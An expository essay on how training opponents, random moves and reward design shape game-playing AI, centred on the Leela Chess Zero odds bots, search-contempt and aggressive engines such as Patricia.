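AlphaZero avoids this problem because its policy target comes from the search, but random moves still affect its value target, the result of the game. According to Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018), AlphaZero makes random choices only in the first 15 moves of a training game.

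Suppose a position is winning only if the player finds five precise moves in a row, and the player misses each one 10% of the time because of random choice. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the average result is $0.9^5=0.59$, although perfect play would score 1. A simpler position that averages 0.7 looks better, even if perfect play would only draw it.

Leela's developers ran into such moves when they reused their training games to train a different kind of network. Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) calls them "temperature blunders". The training data record both the move played and the best move, and the two often differ. Making less use of the first 50 half-moves of each game seemed to help, but the developers changed another setting at the same time and did not test the idea thoroughly.

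### The cliff

The *Cliff walking* example in the *Q-learning* section of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook shows how a learner adapts to its own random moves. A program has to cross a grid, and the shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. The program loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. It picks its direction at random on one step in ten.

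The example compares two learning methods. Both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in square $s$, and both move this estimate towards a target after each step:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r+Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r+\max_a Q(s',a)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step and $s'$ is the next square. In Sarsa, $a'$ is the action the program takes next, random or not. Q-learning uses the best action available, even if the program takes a different one.

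At the edge, one of the four directions leads over the cliff, so each step there has a 2.5% chance of losing 100 points. Over ten such steps, falls lose about 25 points on average, while walking one row further away adds only two steps. Sarsa learns a longer, safer route, while Q-learning learns the shortest one and sometimes falls, so it collects fewer points during training. If the randomness gradually disappears while learning continues, both methods end up with the shortest route.

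Sarsa learns to be cautious rather than to copy the random steps, and caution makes sense for a program that sometimes steps at random. It becomes a weakness if the engineer stops the learning and the random steps at the same time, because the program will keep taking the detour when it no longer needs to. A chess program could learn to avoid sharp positions in the same way, and keep avoiding them in matches where it no longer plays random moves.

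Game-playing systems can also learn the value of best play. Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers (2021), in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, tested a value target based on the search's preferred moves instead of the game's result. With this target, AlphaZero found the best policy in a small problem where it had failed with its original target, and it trained faster and played better in the board games Connect Four and Breakthrough.

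Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, went further and used self-play with random moves 30% of the time. In each position, their program evaluated every legal move and used the value of the best one as its target, so the random moves affected which positions it saw but not the targets it learned from them. In Connect Four and a small version of Hex, where a solver supplies the true values, it learned more accurate values than their version of AlphaZero. The two systems differed in other ways, including their use of search, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from keeping random moves out of the targets. The result does show that a learner can play badly for much of its training and still learn accurate values.

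Targets of this kind have their own error, because the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high. The learner may therefore favour a move that only looks good by luck. In another of the textbook's examples, even after long training, Q-learning chose the worse of two actions about 5% more often than it should have.

### Whose moves, and whose noise?

A developer can check a training setup for copied weakness by taking one position from the training data and identifying which player's moves serve as training targets. The next step is to list the random or handicapped choices that either player made between that position and the value the network has to learn. These choices add noise to the value, and noise that will be absent when the system is in use is a warning sign. The check doesn't reveal which positions are missing from the data.

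Suppose an engineer records games between a chess program and a club player, and trains a network on the winner's moves. Whenever the club player wins, that player's moves become training targets, including any blunders the program did not exploit, because the moves are selected by the game's result rather than by their quality. The same problem arises when a language model learns from a weaker model's answers, and when an odds-game network trains on both colours, if the weaker side's targets are the moves it played.

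Suppose the learner's own search supplies all the policy targets, but the value target is the result against an opponent who plays random moves. The learner isn't trained to imitate those moves, but they still affect the results, so it may learn to set unsound traps. The engineer could remove this effect by using the value under best play as the target instead. The learner would then have less reason to set traps, but it would also learn less about how to beat this particular opponent, and the engineer may have wanted it to learn that.

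## Leela Chess Zero trained against human-like opponents

Sometimes the engineer wants a learner that exploits weak opponents, as in an odds game, where the stronger player starts without a piece and can win only if the other side makes mistakes. Since 2024, volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero for these games against networks that imitate fallible people. Their work is the closest real test of the numbered argument, because a very strong player trained on hundreds of thousands of games against a much weaker one.

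### The dispute over playing without a queen

In 2023, an amateur rated about 1100 removed pieces from Stockfish's side of the board to see how big an advantage was needed to beat it. Without its queen, Stockfish won one game in ten. The amateur avoided gross blunders and exchanged pieces at every opportunity, because an extra queen counts for more as the board empties. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it went about 50 games before losing one. The amateur was making the point about AI risk that extra resources might let people defeat a more intelligent machine, just as extra material can let a weak chess player defeat a much stronger one.

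Other chess players objected that Stockfish was the wrong engine for the experiment. Its developers tune it for games that start level, and a strong engine never loses its queen for nothing in the opening, so its tuning covers almost none of the positions that follow. One person correctly replied that most of these positions could also arise in normal chess. However, they hardly ever arise in games between strong players.

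Critics also pointed out that Stockfish chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply. It doesn't play a slightly worse move to give a beginner a difficult problem. Strong human players often do, and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura once reached an online rating of 2500 while deliberately giving away his queen in every game.

A later argument in a chess programming forum was about what makes a move good when a player is a queen down. Larry Kaufman (2025), a grandmaster who runs the Leela odds bots on his home computers, wrote in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that a lost position has no strongest move, only moves that give better or worse practical chances against an imperfect opponent. Chris Whittington, another forum member, answered that an engine only needs to rank the moves, which it can do with an inaccurate evaluation. Kaufman thought most evaluation functions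 are so unreliable for a side without a queen that their rankings are often worthless.

Kaufman's point follows from the definition of an objectively bad move. If every move loses against perfect play, setting a trap cannot worsen the result. A trap can worsen it only once the opponent has made enough mistakes to level the game. Odds chess is therefore unusually favourable for a learner that exploits errors, at least early in the game.

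### Contempt, the first attempt

The first Leela odds bots used ordinary networks with a setting called *contempt*, which makes the search assume a weaker opponent. Leela Chess Zero added it in version 0.30.0, in 2023. Contempt helped the bots avoid forced exchanges and play reasonable openings, but the networks had still been trained on normal chess. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that play quickly got worse as more pieces were missing. This was worst with missing bishops, which the network seemed to "hallucinate" back onto the board, overlooking the pawn weaknesses their absence created.

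One would expect this from a network that had rarely seen such positions in training. Contempt could change how the search modeled the opponent, but it couldn't make up for the network's limited training on those positions.

### Training with one role for each colour

Kaufman writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the training sets contain 100,000 to 500,000 games. So few games are enough because the developers start from an existing strong network. Kaufman thinks starting from scratch would take millions of games, though it might eventually produce a stronger player.

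Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the games, describes the procedure in the same thread. A Leela network missing one piece plays against a human-like network with a full set. The two never swap colours. One network then trains on both sides of these games, learning to play at odds as one colour and like a human as the other.

The first human-like opponents included versions of Maia meant to imitate players rated 1900 and 2200, and two networks called Elite 1 and Elite 2. The developers later made their own opponents, which they match to the handicap, using a simulated grandmaster for the smaller odds and a simulated master for queen odds.

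In AlphaZero's terms, this amounts to training the policy with a loss of the form

$$-\sum_{s\in\mathcal{W}}\boldsymbol{\pi}(s)^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}(s)\;-\;\sum_{s\in\mathcal{B}}\log p(b\mid s)$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ contains the positions with White, the handicapped side, to move, and $\mathcal{B}$ contains those with Black to move. As before, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ holds the search probabilities and $\mathbf{p}$ the network's own, while $b$ is the move that the human-like network played. The second sum is the imitation loss, so the network also learns the weaker player's blunders.

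The strong side can still avoid those blunders because no position belongs to both sums. The side to move indicates whether the network should output a strong move or a human one. The attuned agent that Hamade and colleagues trained for tag-team chess had no such cue, because the same position could have either partner's move as its target.

The separation shows when the network changes sides. In *LeelaQueenOdds*, the page for a network trained against Maia 1900, notune warns that the network plays Black with reasonable strength only if the user turns on an option called SwapColors. The option swaps the colours before the network evaluates a position, so that the network treats its own side as White. Without it, the network would suggest a weaker player's moves for its own side. It would also face positions absent from its training, since Black always had a queen in those games, so the weak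 play as Black isn't evidence of imitation alone.

Learning human moves for Black could subtly change the network's choices for White, because it uses the same parameters for both colours. Good match results as White can't rule this out. A better test would compare the network's errors as White with the human-like network's errors in the same positions with the colours reversed.

### How predicted mistakes help the stronger side

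The search uses the network's knowledge of human moves. As in the Connect4 experiments, it tries the opponent's predicted replies first. If those replies lose, the move that led to the position gets a high average evaluation. The engine can therefore steer towards positions where its opponent is likely to blunder.

This search doesn't use Maia, according to a comment on *some data from leelapieceodds*, an analysis of the bots' games on Lichess. Maia's tendencies reach the odds bot through the training games. The analysis also notes that this method is limited because the bot learns from a model of many people's combined play and doesn't adapt to its opponent's habits.

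The trained network also made the original contempt setting in the search unnecessary, because training had built the expectation of a fallible opponent into the network itself. Leela Chess Zero reports that the bots now need less search to find reasonable moves and play better when several pieces are missing.

### Results against people

The table gives the main results at knight and rook odds. Every bot in it used a specialised network except the one that played David Navara.

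| Opponents | Missing piece | Time for the human player | Result for the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds per move | 2 wins, 2 draws, 6 losses |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds | 6 wins, 7 draws, 1 loss |
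| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz | 14 points to 2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses |
| Club players and masters in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |

The matches with Navara and Liang come closest to a comparison of the bot before and after training. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the two grandmasters had almost identical ratings. In games at three minutes plus two seconds, the ordinary network with contempt scored 1.5 points out of 6 against Navara, and the specialised network scored 8 out of 10 against Liang. The samples are small and the opponents differed, but the change is large.

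The Lenderman match gave the human player more time. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares the result with three earlier matches in which another engine, Komodo Dragon, gave grandmasters knight odds. Komodo scored a third of the points (3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses), while the Leela bot scored 83%. However, Lenderman's match was unofficial, and he reportedly began to play too fast after ten games.

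Nakamura's loss at knight odds attracted wider attention because he was then ranked second in the world, as The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported. He had also drawn a match of very fast games at queen odds. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, writes that Nakamura expected the larger handicap of a rook to make more difference than it did. He had White in eight of those fourteen games, which gave him a further advantage.

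The training also improved play at handicaps it hadn't used. In the 2024 thread *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, Kaufman wrote that the developers hadn't expected a network trained for knight odds to beat the normal one at rook or queen odds, but it was noticeably stronger at both. Memorizing one opponent's mistakes wouldn't explain this result. Kaufman concluded that the network had learned to play odds chess in general.

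Success against people matters for the same reason, since the bots had trained against imitations of people. The Go adversaries that Wang and colleagues trained against a frozen KataGo won almost every game against it but lost to amateurs. The Leela bots started from a strong network and trained against opponents that made common human errors, so the skills they learned were more widely useful. Kaufman nevertheless thinks it best to regard the bots as optimized against both strong humans and weak engines, since the training opponent is a program.

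### How much depends on human error

The bots' results get worse when people have more time to check their moves. Against grandmasters ranked in the world's top 50, the rook-odds bot won 39 blitz games, drew 11 and lost 9, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Its *performance rating*, an estimate of strength from its results and its opponents' ratings, was 2909 in those games and 2321 in the slower Jerusalem games. The bot still moved at blitz speed in Jerusalem and played up to twelve games at once, so only the humans had extra time.

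The bot's opponents therefore gained nearly 600 rating points from an extra hour or so of thinking, compared with the usual estimate of about 500 in ordinary chess. The trap calculation predicts this kind of loss for the bot, because opponents with more time are less likely to make errors.

Nobody beat the rook-odds bot in Jerusalem with a Lichess accuracy score below 97%, and some people lost with scores of 90% to 92%. Lichess calculates the score by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's evaluations. The bot usually won through complicated tactics. The people who beat it simplified into winning endings, the same plan the 2023 amateur had used against Stockfish.

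Grandmaster Joel Benjamin's results against the bot varied greatly with the size of the handicap. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) reports that in games of ten minutes plus three seconds per move, Benjamin scored 94% when the bot had no queen and 28% when it lacked a rook. At knight odds he won once, drew 14 games and lost 62. Benjamin was then the top-ranked human against the queen-odds bot, so most people would find that bot much harder to beat.

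In 2026 the developers offered $300 to the first titled player who could win a series of blitz games against a bot that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second per move. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won his series, 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on the first day. The next best challenger lost 25 to 32. The bot had no network trained for this handicap and used one trained for rook odds, which is further evidence that the training generalizes.

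### Search-contempt, step by step

Training alone did not stop a deep search from refuting the engine's own tricks, as in Joshi's queen-odds experiment. The developers therefore had to limit the search to about 800 positions, or *nodes*, per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. The limit is higher at smaller odds because the opponents are stronger, so expecting good replies does less harm.

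Joshi's remedy, *search-contempt*, stops the imagined opponent from improving while the engine's own side continues to search:

1. At positions where the engine is to move, the search always uses the normal AlphaZero rule.
2. At positions where the opponent is to move, it uses the same rule until it has made a set number of visits, $N_{scl}$.
3. It then freezes the number of visits to each reply.
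4. On every later visit, it draws a reply at random in proportion to those frozen counts, even if one reply has turned out to be much better than the others.

If reply $a$ has received $N_{scl}(s,a)$ visits by the time of the freeze, its probability from then on is

$$\frac{N_{scl}(s,a)}{N_{scl}}$$

Suppose the engine is evaluating a trap that scores 1 for it if the opponent plays the natural reply and −1 if the opponent plays the refutation. After 40 visits, the search has tried the natural reply 30 times and the refutation 10 times. An ordinary search might give all the remaining visits to the refutation. In that case, the trap's average value after 800 visits would be $(30-770)/800=-0.93$, and the engine would reject it. With search-contempt and a limit of 40, the natural reply keeps a probability of 0.75, and the average stays close to $0.75-0.25=0.5$.

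The limit therefore sets the strength of the imagined opponent. Setting $N_{scl}$ to unlimited restores the ordinary search. For the queen-odds bot, notune recommends a limit of 40 when it plays White and 32 when it plays Black, with more than 10,000 nodes per move in both cases, so the imagined opponent gets a much shorter search than the engine.

Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

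| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

With search-contempt, more computation continued to help. If the win percentages are treated as scores, the rise from the best result without search-contempt to the best result with it equals about 365 rating points. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 points against people online, and notune puts it at 200 for the queen-odds bot. The test opponent may have been easier to exploit than real people, though the bots' online settings may also have differed from those in the experiment.

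The new network and search together greatly improved the queen-odds bot. In October 2024, before it had either, Kaufman calculated that it would break even with players rated about 2080 on Lichess in three-minute games. In March 2025 he estimated the break-even rating at about 2550 in games of five minutes plus three seconds per move, although the longer games should have favoured the human players.

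A frozen opponent can also be too weak. If the search did not visit a refutation of the engine's move before the freeze, it will never consider that reply, and the engine may blunder against a person who finds it. According to Mcgowan, the developers have since used a normal search for some of the opponent's replies, which catches most such blunders, and sampled the rest from the frozen probabilities. The sampled share grows as the search continues. Even this version eventually finds refutations of its own tricks. One proposed solution, borrowed from the Go adversaries, gives the simulated human a separate short search at each turn, without access to the main search's findings.

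### When both sides expect a weak opponent

Joshi also tried search-contempt in ordinary chess, with the same network and settings on both sides. Each player searched 1,000 nodes per move, and its search modeled a weaker opponent than the one it faced.

With ordinary search and little randomness, Leela played about one decisive game for every 20 draws. When the search froze the opponent's replies after five visits, decisive games were about as common as draws. When it froze them after one visit, decisive games outnumbered draws by more than 2.5 to 1. Joshi attributes this to both players starting to choose moves that work against weak opponents but can be objectively bad. The games also contained many more sacrifices, trapped pieces and mating attacks.

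In one of these games, White could have kept the position level with a rook move but pushed a pawn instead. The network's first estimate of the resulting position was 0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1, or almost exactly level. A proper search put it at −0.82, which means White was losing. White had chosen the pawn push because the opponent had not found how to punish it in a five-visit search.

Neither player was weak, and the network did not learn anything during these games. Searching as if the opponent were weak was enough to produce unsound moves. An engineer who finds such moves in a system trained against a weak opponent should therefore check its search settings before concluding that the training caused them.

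Joshi considers these games useful for training because they lead the network into positions it misjudges. Random moves, the usual source of variety, also cause errors. Joshi adjusted search-contempt and random moves to produce the same proportion of decisive games, then played the two methods against each other. Search-contempt won 37 games, drew 46 and lost 17, an advantage of about 70 rating points. Its play was less sound than that of a normal search, but sounder than play with that much randomness. Joshi proposes a schedule for training a network on such games but does not test it.

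### The cost in ordinary chess

The queen-odds network rates its starting position, where White has no queen, as completely equal, although White is lost under perfect play. The network learned its values from games against Maia 1900, and an equal rating is right for those games if the two sides scored about equally in them. In the earlier notation, it has learned $V^{\mu,\nu}$ for a particular human-like $\nu$.

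A bot that estimates the game to be equal has little reason to avoid a draw, and the odds bots often let a human opponent draw early by repeating moves. Kaufman explains that the knight-odds bot's settings assume a strong grandmaster, because the developers care more about avoiding losses to strong players than about beating weak ones. Weaker players accept these draws, while stronger ones tend to play on. This is probably why the rook-odds bot's performance rating in Jerusalem was higher against titled players (2417) than against the whole field (2321). A bot can therefore lose points when its opponent is weaker than its settings assume, as well as when the opponent is stronger.

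notune warns on the queen-odds network's page against using it to analyse or play normal chess, because it is unlikely to work as intended. Kaufman has confirmed that the Lichess bot, which has a strong record at queen odds, used this network from November 2024 until July 2025. If White had its queen, the network would probably evaluate the position as an easy win for White from the first move. It might then score good and mediocre moves almost equally, as with the careless moves discussed earlier.

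There seems to be no published measurement of this network's strength in normal chess. The closest evidence concerns the older bot, which used an ordinary network with contempt. Kaufman (2023), in *LeelaKnightOdds*, describes games in which the person operating Stockfish deliberately gave back the extra piece in the opening, with mixed results. He wrote that Leela with "gigantic Contempt" could not expect to play evenly with Stockfish from a roughly balanced position. He based this judgement on a few informal games, and it is not evidence about the effect of training.

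There are signs that the training also weakened the bots' play within odds games. In early 2025, chess players who followed the trained bots reported that the bots were tactically weaker than normal Leela and sometimes failed to win won endings, although people rarely took advantage. The developers later made the search examine more nodes once a position was no longer objectively lost, and added endgame tables that give the perfect-play result when few pieces remain. Both changes make the bot play more soundly in the part of the game where an unsound move can worsen its result.

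A match between the queen-odds network and the network it started from would measure how much strength at normal chess was lost in the odds training. Both would use ordinary search from the normal starting position, so that search-contempt does not affect the result. The odds network would play some games as White and some as Black, without swapping the colours. If it lost strength equally with both, the likely cause would be distorted values or a lack of recent practice in normal chess. A much larger loss as Black would suggest that the human moves it had learned for that colour caused much of it.

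## Whether an attacking opponent produces an attacking player

The Leela odds bots play for complications, probably because their human-like training opponents made mistakes in complicated positions. Those opponents didn't need to seek complications themselves. If style usually develops this way, a learner's style should depend more on what its opponent handles badly than on the opponent's own style.

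### Four training opponents

Suppose a learner has no particular style at first and trains only on its own moves and the results of its games.

A sound attacker goes for the king only when the position justifies it. Against such an opponent, the learner's king is often in danger, and the learner scores by defending exactly, exchanging the attacking pieces or counterattacking elsewhere. It can also score by preventing the attack, for example by exchanging queens early. Suppose a quiet line scores 0.4 against this opponent, while accepting a sacrifice scores 0.5 with perfect defence. A learner that defends correctly only half the time, and otherwise loses, scores 0.25 after accepting. It will prefer the quiet line and get little practice at defending. The learner could become a skilled defender or merely learn to avoid sharp positions, depending on how much it explores and whether the opponent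 can force an attack.

An unsound attacker sacrifices whether or not the sacrifice works, so the learner keeps reaching positions where it has extra material and an exposed king. If it refutes eight sacrifices in ten, accepting them scores 0.8 on average, so it should learn to defend and to accept every sacrifice. That habit would hurt it against a sound attacker.

The learner could still pick up some attacking style through its value estimates. Chess networks usually receive the position from the point of view of the side to move, so what they learn about danger to one king can also apply to the other. Suppose 30% of the possible sacrifices in some type of position are sound. If the attacker plays only those, sacrifices succeed in almost all of the training games, and the learner may start to try them itself. If the attacker plays every possible sacrifice, most of them fail. The first attacker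 could therefore make the learner's own play more attacking and the second could make it less so, even though both mainly teach defence and counter-attack.

A learner that trains against a poor defender learns to attack, even if that opponent never attacks. Suppose a quiet plan scores 0.6 against this opponent and an attack scores 0.8, though the attack would score only 0.3 against a good defender. The learner will attack, and many of its attacks will be unsound. But this happens only if the opponent is worse at defending than at other parts of the game. If it is so weak that quiet play also scores 0.8, training will not favor attacking.

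The last opponent is a copy of the learner that gets a bonus for attacking. If the copy has its own network and the bonus is worth 0.1 points, it will attack whenever doing so lowers its expected result by less than 0.1. The learner then faces a slightly unsound attacker, and should learn to defend and counter-attack. If both sides instead share one network with no input showing which side gets the bonus, the learner is also trained to attack, because of the bonus rather than the opponent's style.

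### Measuring style apart from strength

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that two agents can reach the same score, one with aggressive, risky tactics and the other with cautious play. Win rates therefore can't show whether these predictions are right.

The best-known measure for chess programs is the Engine Aggressiveness Statistics (EAS) score, by the computer chess tester Stefan Pohl. It combines the rates of sacrifices, short wins and unnecessary draws. In the forum thread *Seer 2.0.0*, Pohl explains that the tool uses percentages, so an engine with more wins needs proportionally more sacrifices to get the same score. The score can rise when results get worse. In *Release of my Engines Aggressiveness Statistic Tools*, Pohl reports that a Stockfish version with a new type of network scored fewer points and drew more often than its predecessor, but sacrificed more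 and had more short wins.

Early versions of the EAS-Tool looked only at games the engine won. Pohl reports in *Major update for my EAS-Tool* that version 4.1 added draws. Sacrifices in lost games still don't count, which is a serious gap when testing whether a learner has become an unsound attacker. In *Release : Chess System Tal EXTREME*, Berger (2026) posted a game in which an experimental engine called Absurd sacrificed heavily and lost. Berger thought the same play would probably have seemed "amazing" if it had won.

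A count of sacrifices also leaves out how the positions arose. In a discussion started by a programmer who wanted to measure his networks' styles, a forum member argued that most engines will play a sacrifice once it is available, and that style shows in how an engine steers the game towards such positions. Ferdy (2019), in *Leela Nets for Human Training and "Style"*, proposed counting how often an engine chose the same move as Mikhail Tal, a world champion famous for his sacrifices. The test would use positions from Tal's games where neither side was far ahead and the two best moves were fairly close in value, which excludes many positions where strength alone decides the move. Another participant warned that Tal often sacrificed incorrectly just to confuse matters, so any filter based on engine evaluations might treat part of his style as error.

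Game length depends heavily on the opponent. In one test of the engine Patricia, described below, 44% of its wins included a sacrifice, while each of its six opponents sacrificed in at most 2% of theirs. But only 18% of Patricia's wins were short, compared with 35% for one of those opponents. Patricia was the weakest engine in the test, which probably made quick wins harder.

Avoiding exchanges is another possible sign of an attacking player, and it can be measured by how long pieces stay on the board. But the opponent can force exchanges, and a blocked position can keep every piece on the board without either side attacking.

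Penalizing draws can also create odd incentives. One programmer objected that penalizing long draws may encourage early repetition, and that penalizing short ones may discourage sacrifices that could end in perpetual check. Pohl replied in *Question for Stefan about his EAS tool* that his tool mainly penalizes early draws with many pieces still on the board.

In *Aggression Test*, Chesskobra asked for evidence that an engine is equally aggressive against stronger and weaker opponents. Patricia's first test matches suggest that it may not be. Kulju, who wrote Patricia, reports in *patricia devlog* that the first version had an EAS score of 137,990 in 1,000 games against an engine it beat easily, and 58,188 in 1,000 games against an engine of about its own strength. The styles of learners trained against different opponents therefore need to be compared in games against the same opponents.

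### Changing the reward for a draw

An engineer can make a system take more risks by making draws worth less. Suppose a sharp move wins 40% of the time and loses otherwise, while a safe one always draws. The sharp move averages 0.4 points, so the safe move is better when a draw is worth the normal 0.5. If the engineer lowers that value to 0.3, the sharp move becomes the better choice, although it still scores fewer points under the normal rules.

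Chess engines usually do this with a contempt setting during play rather than by changing the training reward. By default, Patricia scores avoidable draws 0.3 pawns lower than it otherwise would. But Patricia also has several other features that encourage aggression, so its games don't show how much this one contributes. The forum member who stressed steering said that the engine Houdini 6 had its most attractive style with contempt set to 10, but that the default was 2 because higher settings made it weaker.

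### Selecting the training games

The closest chess example of an engine learning to attack from a bad defender is Willow, an earlier engine by Adam Kulju. When generating Willow's training games, Kulju had the engine play its second-best move 5% of the time. This rarely changed the result in quiet positions, but when a player was under heavy attack, the second-best move often lost because only one move could hold the position.

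Suppose a defender must find ten such moves in a row. With a 5% error rate, it survives with probability $0.95^{10}=0.60$. If survival means a draw and failure a loss, an attack that should only draw now scores 0.7 for the attacker. The attacker makes random errors too, but it may have several good moves to choose from. The training data therefore contained more wins for attackers, and Kulju says that the network learned to favour attacking positions. In the cliff example, a program learned to avoid the edge because of its own random steps, whereas this network learned to push its opponent into positions where a random error would lose.

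The errors made Willow about 30 rating points weaker, and Kulju eventually returned to normal training games. His account fits the prediction, but he doesn't compare style scores for networks trained with and without the errors.

Patricia used a different method. Its first network learned from games played by Willow. Kulju then tried for months, with hundreds of networks, to make it more aggressive by training it further on selected positions. One failed attempt used about 8.25 million positions from games that a filter had marked as interesting.

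*patricia devlog* (Pohl and Kulju, 2024) describes the successful filter, which compared the material on the board with the evaluation from a search. It kept a position if the two differed by more than three pawns and by more than three quarters of the evaluation's size. For example, a position with level material and an evaluation of +4 passes, because one side has a large advantage without extra material. If one side is a rook up and the evaluation is +8, the position fails because the rook explains much of the advantage.

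This left about 100 million positions. Kulju trained the existing network on them with very small updates, because slightly larger ones could lower its rating by 200 points. The retrained Patricia reached an EAS score of 330,048 over 3,000 games against stronger engines, with the other features meant to encourage aggression switched off. In that test, 44% of its wins included a sacrifice. Changes to the search later raised the score to 378,056.

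Training produced an attacking player without an attacking opponent. The training positions came from Willow's games, and Willow 3.0 sacrificed in only 1.55% of its wins in the same test, although the versions that generated the data may have sacrificed more. The filter probably worked by removing the many ordinary positions where material predicts the result well. The network then learned mostly from exceptions, so it became more likely to rate an attack as worth the missing pieces.

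The current version of the chess engine Patricia combines two networks with search bonuses for giving up material and for having a better position than the material suggests. Kulju says in *Patricia Chess Engine* that the retrained network was the main source of Patricia 3's aggressiveness.

Pohl, in *Patricia*, gives strength and style scores for later versions, each based on 14,000 games against opponents with the same average rating:

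| Engine | Strength rating | EAS score | Wins with a sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patricia 3.1 | 3209 | 712,625 | 51.6% |
| Patricia 4.0 | 3381 | 555,597 | 47.0% |
| Patricia 5.0 | 3465 | 643,722 | 50.8% |
| Patricia 5.0 with a more aggressive network | 3395 | 750,655 | 57.3% |
| Patricia 5.1 | 3509 | 619,647 | 54.7% |
| Chess System Tal Extreme | 3265 | 818,536 | 55.3% |

An engine below the very top can become stronger and more aggressive at the same time, as Patricia did between versions 4.0 and 5.0. But the table also shows that the more aggressive network weakened Patricia 5.0 by 70 points. This gives some support to chess programmers who think style is just a collection of inferior moves that disappears as an engine improves.

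### Rewarding players for being different

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, changed AlphaZero's reward directly. They trained a team of ten players to play good chess in different ways. All ten shared one network, with an extra input identifying the player. One player, player 0, trained only on results. The others also received a reward for differing from their teammates:

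$$r^i=\lambda\,r_{\text{result}}+(1-\lambda)\,r^i_{\text{diff}}$$

To calculate the second part, the program describes each position by a list of numbers $\phi$, which records where the pieces stand and which castling moves remain possible. The average of this list over player $i$'s games is $\psi^i$. If $j$ is the teammate with the most similar average, the reward is

$$r^i_{\text{diff}}=\left(1-\left(\frac{\lVert\psi^i-\psi^j\rVert}{\ell_0}\right)^3\right)\phi\cdot(\psi^i-\psi^j)$$

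If player $i$ puts a bishop on g2 more often than its nearest teammate does, having a bishop there increases its reward, so the difference grows. The constant $\ell_0$ sets the target distance between players. At half that distance the bracketed term is 0.875, at the full distance it is zero, and beyond it the reward favors becoming more similar again. This keeps the players from playing ever stranger chess just to be different.

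The players did form different habits. One usually advanced its g-pawn to develop a bishop behind it, while another castled late and sometimes on the queen's side. White's queen stayed on the board for 48% of the game with one player and 52% with another. Across 3,233 opening positions, the team of players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when searching with 400 simulations, the number used in training. With 100,000 simulations the average fell to 1.65, so deeper search removed some of the differences.

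The team played as many training games in total as an ordinary AlphaZero that Zahavy and colleagues trained for comparison. In matches from 74 unbalanced openings, player 0 was about 30 rating points stronger than that AlphaZero. Choosing the best player for each opening, based on its results in other games, raised the advantage to 50 points. The team also solved more than twice as many of the hardest puzzles as player 0, counting a puzzle as solved if any player found the answer.

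The reward favours difference in general, so it can't produce an attacker on request. The results do show that players can develop different styles without facing opponents that already have them. Zahavy and colleagues trained only on the moves of the player that was learning at the time, because they expected that training on the opponent's moves as well would cancel the differences.

They compared six rules for choosing each player's opponents, with and without the reward for difference. No rule produced players that were clearly better at solving puzzles. This is one of the few chess experiments that varied the training opponents, but it compared the players' puzzle results rather than their styles.

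In another experiment, an ordinary AlphaZero began half of its self-play games from positions in two sets of difficult puzzles, without being given the solutions. Its solve rate rose from 12% to 76% on one set and from 4% to 96% on the other. When one family of puzzles was left out of training entirely, the system solved only 12% of that family. Starting positions can therefore greatly change how well a system plays, though mostly in similar positions. Starting games in the middle of an attack might make a system better at attacking, but the puzzle results don't show whether it would then choose to attack from a normal start.

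### What happens when opponents or rewards vary

Fighting games give clearer evidence about rewards. In *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019) trained aggressive, balanced and defensive agents for the game *Blade & Soul*. The aggressive agent lost more points for each moment that passed and for keeping its distance. The defensive agent had neither penalty, and its reward gave more weight to its own health. All three faced opponents from a shared pool containing every style, and Oh and colleagues report that they learned to handle the other styles while keeping their own. Since the agents shared a pool, the rewards must account for most of the difference in style.

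*Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) extends this approach to a single agent that can play in 20 styles. Its training reward depends on which style a user requests. Over 57,000 test battles, the agent faced the same 19 enemies in every style. When asked to remove parts from its enemies, it removed about twice as many as in other styles. Agents trained on only one style didn't always play that style better than the 20-style agent.

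Rewarding a player for attacking doesn't guarantee that its attacks will work. In *Diverse Behavior Is What Game AI Needs* (2019), a standard learning method with a reward for aggression produced an aggressive fighter that failed to win, while a method that also searched over different rewards produced one that was aggressive and won.

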